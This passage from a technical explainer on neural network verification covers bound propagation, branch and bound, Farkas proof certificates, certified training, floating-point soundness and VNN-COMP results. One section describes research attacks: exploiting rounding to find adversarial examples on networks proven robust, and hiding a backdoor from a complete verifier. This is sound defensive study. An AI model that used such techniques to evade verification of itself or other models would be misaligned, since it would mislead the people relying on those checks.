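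Training on counterexamples can leave a network that satisfies the property but is hard to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) therefore recommends also using the verifier's bounds in training. The method divides the states into boxes, computes a bound on the violation in each box, and trains the networks to lower these bounds. It splits boxes where necessary. Training can still include an additional loss on counterexamples.

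A controller may also need repair after deployment, for example when a new obstacle makes some states unsafe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) changes only the last layer of the certificate, and only for a region around the new unsafe states. If the states from 2 to 3 become unsafe, the repair region might run from 1 to 4. A linear program imposes the conditions on a finite grid of states, with a margin that covers the gaps between them. This method needs only one repair step and no further counterexamples, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

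## Proving that no counterexample exists

The repair loop stops when a verifier returns UNSAT. For the two-neuron network with the repaired weight w = 1.5, the graph confirms this result because y is lowest at the two ends of the interval, where it is 0.5 and 0.25. A network with hundreds of inputs can't be graphed this way, so the verifier needs an argument that covers all possible input values at once.

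### Why UNSAT is the harder answer

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. The harder part of the proof shows that a fast method for ReLU networks would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

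They proved the hard half by translating a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. In a simplified version of the translation, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Its output is a sum of two kinds of term:

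- For the clause "p or q or not r", the network adds ReLU(r − p − q). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
- For each letter p, the network adds p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between.

No term can be negative, so the output is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output is always above 0" therefore fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could decide such properties quickly, even just for networks with one hidden layer like this one, could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

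A counterexample to this property is a list of input values. A proof that none exists has to rule out every combination of true and false values, and nobody knows how to do that briefly in all cases. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that a method for writing short proofs of every UNSAT answer would establish that NP = coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, and they may well not be. But this result concerns the worst case, and many practical queries are much easier. Most of the methods below try to prove as much as possible before splitting into cases.

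### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, one layer at a time. For an affine map, an output's lower bound combines the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. Its upper bound uses the opposite ones. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method applies it to both bounds.

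For the repaired network, the results are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | −1 | 1 |
| x − 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| −x | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1 |
| y = 1 − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5·ReLU(−x) | −0.25 | 1 |

The lower bound on y is 1 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.25, which does not prove the property because y must be above 0. The bound is too low because it combines outputs that no single x produces. The first neuron outputs 0.5 only at x = 1, and the second outputs 1 only at x = −1. The calculation misses this conflict because it uses only the range of each neuron's output, not the inputs that produce each value.

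Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves this. Between −1 and 0, the first neuron always outputs 0, so y is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Between 0 and 1, the second neuron always outputs 0, so y is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The two halves cover every allowed input, which proves the property.

### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of x and often avoids the split. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output a satisfies

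a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The three lines enclose a triangle, and Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, shows that this triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. No relaxation built from straight lines can be tighter if it treats each neuron separately and uses only l and u.

Both neurons have negative output weights, so the lowest y comes from the highest possible neuron outputs. The upper lines are

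ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.25x + 0.25
ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x

Substituting them into the formula for y gives

y ≥ 1 − 1.5(0.25x + 0.25) − 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.375 − 0.125x

This is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0.25. The relaxation therefore proves the property without a split, and in this case the bound equals the true minimum.

CROWN, a widely used method, computes a lower bound on the output of deeper networks by working backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with a line that bounds it from above if the neuron's coefficient is negative, or from below if the coefficient is positive. At the first layer, the bound is a linear function of the input, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute.

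The lower line leaves a choice, because any line a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU's graph. The choice of α can matter a great deal. Consider another small network on the same interval:

y = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Its true minimum is 0.1. With the lower line αx for the first neuron and the upper line for the second, the relaxation gives y ≥ (α − 0.25)x − 0.15:

| α | Lower bound on y |
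| --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.9 |
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 |

α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to improve a proof rather than an attack, by searching for values of α that raise the lower bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can make the bound weaker but never wrong. In this example, even the best α gives a negative bound, so the verifier has to split.

### Branch and bound

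In branch and bound, the verifier computes a lower bound for each case. If the bound is not positive and the verifier finds no counterexample there, it splits the case in two and repeats the process on each part, as Charon does.

A split can divide an input's range, as at x = 0 above, or fix a neuron as active or inactive. In the last example, the verifier can split on the second neuron. If it is inactive, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x), which is at least 0.1. If it is active, x is at least 0.5 and y = 0.6. The property holds in both cases.

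Splitting is valid in a proof because the parts cover the whole, so any counterexample to the original case must appear in at least one part. The verifier therefore has to check every part, whereas a search for a violation can stop at the first one it finds. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) separates verifiers that split from those that do not. CROWN and interval bounds finish in a single pass, and whether they prove the property depends on how tight the relaxation is. For a verifier that splits, the amount of computation depends on how many subproblems it has to solve.

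Much of the progress in verification has come from reducing that number. Kaulen and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the leading tool in the verification competition, combines several techniques:

- It builds the constraints from earlier splits into the bound computation itself and runs this on graphics processors.
- It adds cutting planes, which are further linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of neuron values.
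- It discards parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation. In the verification of Lyapunov functions, this shrank the problems and the total running time by more than half.

A verifier can also learn from dead ends. In the two-neuron network, for example, the neurons are never both active. A verifier that discovers this can record the rule "neuron 1 or neuron 2 is inactive" and skip any later case where both are active. NeuralSAT, another leading tool, borrows this technique from solvers for logic puzzles. In a large network, one such rule can eliminate a huge number of cases. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes attaching evidence to each learned rule so that another program can check it, but reports no experiments.

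### The Farkas lemma

A verifier that returns "no counterexample" after checking a million cases could have made a mistake in any of them. A proof certificate records the reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. For neural networks, the certificate usually consists of the tree of case splits and, for each final case, evidence that it has no solution.

The evidence comes from the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Write the inequalities of one case as Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables. The lemma says that they have no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers λ such that

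λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

If each inequality is multiplied by its entry in λ and the results are added, all the variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ a negative number. For example:

x ≤ 1
−x ≤ −2

The second line is x ≥ 2 with both sides multiplied by −1. With both multipliers equal to 1, the sum is 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no x satisfies both lines. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

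The same method certifies the repaired two-neuron network. The query asks for an x with y ≤ 0. Let a₁ and a₂ stand for the outputs of the two neurons, so that y ≤ 0 becomes −1.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ ≤ −1. After a split on neuron 1, the certificate has two leaves:

| Neuron 1 | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive | a₁ ≤ 0; a₂ ≤ 1; −1.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ ≤ −1 | 1.5; 0.5; 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
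| Active | a₁ − x ≤ −0.5; x ≤ 1; a₂ ≤ 0; −1.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ ≤ −1 | 1.5; 1.5; 0.5; 1 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |

The inequality a₂ ≤ 0 in the second row needs its own justification. If neuron 1 is active, x is at least 0.5, so −x is negative and neuron 2 outputs 0. This step uses the definition of the ReLU, which is not linear, so multipliers alone cannot express it. The certificate has to include the inequality as a lemma, and the checker has to implement the rule used to derive it.

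The same query also has a certificate that needs no split. It combines the two upper lines from the linear relaxation with x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0. With multipliers 1.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 1, these four inequalities sum to the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.25. A better relaxation can thus make the tree smaller. Gokavarapu also proves that a case with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. Here the three variables are x, a₁ and a₂, so the limit is four, and the certificate uses all four.

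### Certificates from Marabou

Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to create the first verifier that produces such certificates for neural networks. It stores one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and another for its current upper bound. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the difference between the two lists gives the multipliers for the contradiction. Keeping only the latest lists saves memory, because a run can tighten bounds many thousands of times and most of those steps are not used in the final proof.

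The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the query. It then confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU, that each lemma follows one of the permitted rules, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 to be UNSAT. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates, and accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. They then passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one UNSAT in less than 20 seconds. Marabou's UNSAT answers were therefore correct even where the certificates had faults, which were probably caused by rounding.

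Producing the certificates added only 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the query. But that figure comes from comparing two versions of Marabou that both lacked some of its usual methods for tightening bounds, because the certificates did not yet support them. The slowdown relative to Marabou at its fastest was therefore larger. The certificates also did not cover preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins.

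Memory turned out to be a bigger problem than time. In a 2025 study of proof minimisation, Isac and colleagues gave the version of Marabou that produces certificates 16 gigabytes for each ACAS Xu query, and it ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries. They shrank the certificates by removing lemmas that no leaf depends on and loosening bounds that were tighter than necessary. For example, the contradiction in the first row of the table above holds for any limit on a₂ below 2. If Marabou had used a lemma to lower this limit from 1.9 to 1, the certificate could omit that lemma.

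The table gives averages for queries that every version solved. The size is the number of lists of multipliers in a certificate:

| Queries | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| Robustness of a digit classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
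| Robustness of text classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Robustness of a wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |

For the digit classifier, checking the original certificates took longer than the verification itself, which averaged 1,278 seconds. Minimisation made verification 24% slower but reduced the checking time by much more. On ACAS Xu, removing the unused lemmas alone prevented every memory failure, and Marabou then completed 107 UNSAT queries instead of 82.

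Merging neurons could shrink certificates further, since a smaller network usually needs fewer splits. In a 2025 paper, Elboher and colleagues proposed a two-part certificate for this, which they had not yet tested. One part shows that the property holds for the simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

### Certificates for faster verifiers

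Marabou is no longer among the fastest verifiers, so certificates that work only with Marabou are of limited use. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) introduces a certificate format for any verifier that splits on neurons. The certificate lists only which neurons are active or inactive in each final case. For the repaired two-neuron network, it would have two entries, "neuron 1 inactive" and "neuron 1 active". The checker writes each case as a mixed-integer program and uses Gurobi to check whether it has a solution.

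The format was tested on 400 UNSAT queries about 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, NeuralSAT proved and the new checker confirmed 363 properties, while Marabou and its checker managed 70. Much of this difference comes from the speed of the verifiers, not the checkers. A fairer comparison of the checkers used certificates for 54 queries that Marabou had solved. The slowest certificate took Marabou's checker 785 seconds and the new checker 38.

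The certificates are also short, averaging 95 cases with NeuralSAT and 230 with α,β-CROWN, though some had more than 10,000. They can be this short because they contain no multipliers, which leaves more work for the checker. In an average NeuralSAT case, the state of about 600 neurons was still undecided, so each case can be a hard problem in itself. The checker did not confirm between 0.6% and 6.3% of the certificates, depending on the verifier and its settings.

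The new checker is fast and has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier. But it relies on Gurobi, a large commercial program whose rounding errors could affect the answer. It therefore gives a weaker guarantee than checking a list of Farkas multipliers, which requires no solver. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against mistakes.

### Who checks the checker?

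Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that could contain bugs and rounding errors. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, argues that proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, because it is a large library that runs on several platforms. A checker can be small enough to prove correct. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a system that uses the same language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that it accepts only valid certificates. Komendantskaya describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

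Proofs about programs have been expensive because experts had to write them by hand, but AI is changing this. In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked version of the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days. Proving that a checker with a few hundred lines of code is correct is a much smaller task. Similar agents could probably prove checkers correct for many more layer types and kinds of bound, and perhaps verify whole verifiers, which seemed out of reach in 2025.

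This would make UNSAT answers more trustworthy but would not make hard queries easy. A checker needs to be proved correct only once, but every new network and property needs its own search and certificate. AI may also find better search strategies, but if P ≠ NP, no program, including one written by AI, can answer every query in polynomial time.

### Certified training

Engineers can also make the proof easier by changing the network. Adversarial training may lower only an underestimate of the worst-case loss, whereas certified training lowers a number U that is proven to be at least as large as that loss:

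minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of U(θ, x, y), where U(θ, x, y) ≥ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The simplest version uses interval bounds. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on each wrong label's score over all allowed changes, then calculates the cross-entropy loss U from these bounds. If U is below log 2, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image.

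However, a loose bound also penalizes networks that are already safe. In the two-neuron network with output weight w and loss max(0, 0.1 − y), interval bounds give y ≥ 0.5 − 0.5w. At w = 1.5 this is −0.25, so U is 0.35, although the true worst-case loss is 0. Training continues until w falls to 0.8. The linear relaxation gives y ≥ 1 − 0.5w at x = 1, so training with it could stop at w = 1.8. Interval training therefore cannot fit data that require a steep drop on the right, even though a steeper network would also satisfy the property.

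Interval bounds have often worked best for training image classifiers, even though tighter bounds are available. Jovanović and colleagues found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) that tighter relaxations can make U change abruptly or react too strongly when the weights change slightly, which makes U hard to minimise by gradient descent.

### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to verify

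Adversarial training can make verification easier than ordinary training does. Reluplex, for example, finished more searches on the adversarially trained version of Carlini and colleagues' small digit classifier. But adversarial training doesn't directly optimize for tight bounds. Many neurons can still switch between active and inactive within the allowed set, and every such neuron loosens the relaxation and may require a split. The relaxation errors also build up from layer to layer, so the bounds for a deep network can be too wide for a proof even if no counterexample exists.

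Certified training pushes many neurons to stay either active or inactive throughout the allowed set, which makes them linear there. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao et al., 2018) encourages this directly by adding a term to the loss, which made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

Hybrid methods try to combine the accuracy of adversarial training with the provability of certified training. In *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (2022), Müller and colleagues first run an attack, then compute interval bounds only for a small box around the point it finds. De Palma and colleagues mix the two losses in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023):

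loss = (1 − β) · (loss at the attacked point) + β · U

With β = 0 this is adversarial training, and with β = 1 it is certified training. For values in between, the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case, so a low training loss is not enough to prove that no counterexample exists. A verifier that uses branch and bound has to check each image after training.

### Certified accuracy

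Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. It is a lower limit on the share that is truly robust, just as accuracy under attack is an upper limit. The table gives rounded results for CIFAR-10:

| ε | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | De Palma and colleagues' hybrid loss | 80% | 63% |
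| 8/255 | De Palma and colleagues' hybrid loss | 53% | 35% |
| 8/255 | SortNet, an architecture designed for certification | 55% | 40% |

These results are from 2022 and 2023, so the best figures today may be higher. Progress at ε = 8/255 had been slow until then. Interval training had already reached about 32% in 2018.

Ordinary networks label about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 40 percentage points more than networks trained for certification at this ε. The gap is much smaller for Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but its certified accuracy is unknown because the network is too large and too hard to bound.

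Better verifiers alone would not close this gap, because most of it comes from training, which has to give up accuracy to make the proof possible. For networks with certified training, the accuracy under attack is usually only a few points above the certified accuracy, so the verifier already proves robustness for most of the inputs on which the network is robust.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that a large enough majority guarantees the same label for every image within a certain Euclidean distance of the original. The method doesn't require computing bounds inside the network and works with networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to the network itself.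 In practice, the guarantee also has a small, chosen probability of being wrong, because the program estimates the majority from a finite sample.

### How large a network can be

The number of neurons is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. What matters more is how many neurons can change state within the allowed set, which depends on ε and on how the network was trained. The examples in this table show what verifiers have handled under favourable conditions:

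| Method | Example of a large network |
| --- | --- |
| Marabou with Farkas certificates | 1,750 ReLUs |
| NeuralSAT with Duong and colleagues' certificates | Several thousand neurons and up to 1.7 million weights |
| Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer programs | More than 100,000 ReLUs, most of them fixed in one state |
| Verifiers in the 2025 competition | VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights |

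The queries about VGG-16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and those that allow changes to only a few pixels are much easier. Kaulen and colleagues also report that α,β-CROWN supports recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind large language models. However, no current verifier can prove a comparable property of a whole language model, because these models have billions of weights and the computed bounds would become far too loose long before the last layer. Certificates are available only for even smaller networks than verifiers can handle, so users have to trust the verifier's UNSAT answer without a certificate for the largest networks in the table.

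## Where a proof and the running network come apart

A verifier's UNSAT result usually applies to an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of most operations. If the two networks give different outputs for an allowed input, the deployed one can violate a property that the verifier correctly proved for the idealised one. This can happen even when the verifier has no bugs, so it is a different problem from the kind of bug that SoundnessBench exposed.

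### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks compute with floating-point numbers, which consist of a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. The number 2^24, or 16,777,216, fits exactly into single precision, but 2^24 + 1 does not, so the computer rounds it back to 2^24. The value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore depends on the precision and on which step comes first:

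| Calculation | Single precision | Double precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 | 0 | 1 |
| (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron adds up many products, and the order of these additions can vary. Software often splits a long sum among parallel processors and then combines the partial sums. How it does this can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. Some programs combine partial sums in whatever order they arrive, so a network can give slightly different outputs when run twice on the same input.

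The differences are usually tiny, because one rounding in single precision normally changes a result by at most 6 parts in 100 million. They matter when the network's output is very close to the limit in the specification, or when large numbers cancel and leave a small result, as in the table.

The verifier also makes rounding errors. A verifier that computes bounds can guard against them by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs usually have no such safeguard.

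### Adversarial examples for verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found adversarial examples for images on which a verifier had proved the network robust. They used Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier on two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits with ε = 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Rounding has little effect on an image with a comfortable margin, so they looked for images with almost none:

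1. Darken a verified image until the verifier can only just prove the network robust on it.
2. Use the solver to find an allowed change that almost makes another label win.
3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels, staying within ε, until the running network gives the wrong label.

They tried 32 images from each dataset. The second step succeeded for 18 digits and 26 CIFAR-10 images, and the solver was too slow on the rest. They then attacked five implementations of each network, all with the same weights:

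| How the computer evaluates the layers | Digits: successful attacks | CIFAR-10: successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| Convolution on an ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication on a graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Convolution on a graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd convolution on a graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution needs fewer multiplications but makes larger rounding errors. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel very slightly, the Winograd output fluctuated about 100 times as much as the others. The counts differ between rows even though the weights are the same, so whether a network is robust near the boundary depends partly on the software that runs it. But these images were chosen to lie near the boundary, so the counts don't show how often an ordinary verified image would fail. A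 revised version of Jia and Rinard (2020) also describes networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

An attacker can also exploit rounding errors inside the solver. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose true robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier computed, because rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver hid the violations. They could also add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, without the verifier detecting it. Very small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues conjectured that other numerical attacks were possible.

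### Theoretical and practical soundness

Rounding bounds outwards prevents the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that it does not solve the whole problem. They distinguish two kinds of soundness:

- A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain every output of the network over real numbers, despite any rounding in the verifier's own calculations.
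- A verifier is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, including outputs that vary with the order of operations.

They conclude that none of the leading verifiers they know of is practically sound.

The sum above shows why the first kind does not imply the second. Suppose a verifier works in single precision, rounds outwards and computes 2^24 − 2^24 first. No step needs rounding, so its interval is [1, 1]. This is correct over real numbers, but a deployed single-precision network that computes 2^24 + 1 first outputs 0. Using double precision in the verifier would not fix this, because the result is then 1 in either order.

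Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, interval bounds computed with one order of addition need not contain the outputs that another order produces. Their proof also covers the more precise variants of interval analysis that verifiers use for theoretical soundness.

If the network is known to compute 2^24 + 1 first, the verifier can add in the same order. Rounding outwards then gives an interval from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2 for the first step and from 0 to 2 for the result, which contains the network's output of 0. If the order is unknown, the bounds must hold for every possible order. There are three ways to add three numbers two at a time, and more than 34 million ways to add ten. A first-layer neuron in a digit classifier typically adds 784 products, so checking each order separately is infeasible. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve.

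Networks can be built to behave differently in different environments, for example by classifying normally in one and switching labels in another that uses a different precision or order of operations. Several well-known verifiers were tested on such networks, and each missed at least some of this behaviour.

These tests show that the verifiers are not practically sound, but they used networks designed to make the verifiers give wrong answers, so they do not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. The result matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier and then runs it on different hardware.

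### Rounding in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, offers some evidence on ordinary networks. The experiments concern a method that relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a function can change. If an input moves by a distance ε, the correct label's lead over another label falls by at most L·ε. The network is therefore robust at that input if

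lead > L·ε

for every other label, with the appropriate L for each.

Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that performs this check with exact fractions. Its developers had proved the certifier correct, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. L usually overestimates how fast the lead can fall, so the certificates might have held despite rounding errors.

Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only for values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A second search, using real test images and the usual values of ε (0.141 to 0.3 in Euclidean distance), found no false certificates for the networks as trained.

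Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger while the outputs over real numbers stayed nearly the same. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But the same search now found false certificates for 24 of them. It also found 204 for a classifier of clothing images (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

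Rounding therefore seems to be a minor risk at the usual values of ε for a network trained honestly and run in single precision. But a certifier that models only real-number arithmetic can't distinguish such a network from one that somebody has altered.

### Making the proof match the deployment

One way to close the gap is to keep the processor, the software version and the order of operations fixed. The same input then always gives the same output, and a verifier can model that exact program. Some researchers translate the network into C and use a program verifier that understands floating-point arithmetic. According to Murray, these verifiers are still limited to small networks. One benchmark for them goes up to 170,000 weights, and they solve few of its problems. Fixing the order of operations may also slow the network, and a new processor or library can invalidate the proof.

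Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole multiple of a small unit. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided they fit into the available memory. With 32-bit integers, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is always 1.

Jia and Rinard suggest a related method that still works on floating-point hardware. Suppose all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of 0.1. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 0.01. If the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact sum. The restricted network computes a different function from the original, so it needs its own proof and may be less accurate.

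The third approach keeps floating-point arithmetic and includes its errors in the proof. Jia and Rinard proposed this too, but warned that it could make verification much more complicated and that a tight limit on the error might be hard to find. Murray's new certifier does it for the Lipschitz method by requiring

lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

The lead is now the deployed network's lead on the original image. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at that image, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both terms are necessary because L applies only to the network over real numbers. In floating point, the output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. The proof therefore uses E₁ to compare the deployed and real-number networks at the original image, L to bound how much the real-number network's lead changes between the two inputs, and E₂ to compare the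 two networks at the other input.

Murray's error limits depend on the absolute values of the numbers in a sum, so they hold for every order of addition without a separate check of each. For 2^24, 1 and −2^24, the absolute values add up to about 2^25. Each of the two additions can contribute an error of up to about 2^−24 times this total, so the combined error is at most about 4. The exact sum is 1, so the computed sum lies between about −3 and 5, a range that includes both 0 and 1.

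Such limits are loose when large numbers cancel, and this makes the certifier reject some inputs that are in fact robust. Murray recovers part of the loss by also running the network in double precision and replacing some worst-case estimates with measurements. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in each case:

| Dataset | Real numbers only | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
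| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is large only for CIFAR-10. The rounding terms grow with the Euclidean norm of the input. For CIFAR-10, this norm plus ε is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for the classifier that recognizes 62 kinds of character. Network size does not explain the difference in loss, because the two classifiers have the same architecture.

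Murray's new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the usual values of ε. After a calculation of up to about three minutes for each network, it takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. With single-precision rounding included, it kept at least 76.6% of its verified accuracy on all five image classifiers, while ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, kept between 1.3% and 70% on four of the five.

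The method certified nothing in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, although many large networks now run with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory does not cover hardware that merges several operations or departs from the standard rules for rounding. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that implements it is not verified.

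### How the competition judges verdicts

VNN-COMP has the same mismatch, because its organisers settle disputes about mathematical properties by replaying counterexamples in floating point. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier competitions. They therefore scored the tools twice, first by requiring an exact violation and then by accepting inputs that missed one by up to 0.000001. The tolerance increased the number of incorrect results for five of the seven tools:

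| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The other two, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no incorrect results under either rule. For each tool in the table, the number of accepted UNSAT answers fell by exactly as much as the number of incorrect results rose, so the tolerance turned accepted proofs into errors. This moved NNV from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

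A tool can be charged with these extra errors even when its proof is correct. In the two-neuron network with w = 1.999999, the lowest output is 0.0000005, so the property "y is above 0" is true. But with a tolerance of 0.000001, x = 1 counts as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property would lose 150 points. SobolBox is an exception because it infers UNSAT from samples instead of proving it.

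The 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe avoid this penalty, because only an exact violation can overturn another tool's UNSAT answer. The organisers also fixed the software versions for the replay, but they ran it on the processor of the machine each team had chosen. They acknowledge that borderline cases may change with the details of execution.

Thirteen tools entered the July 2026 competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total, and the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points:

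| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Incorrect results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
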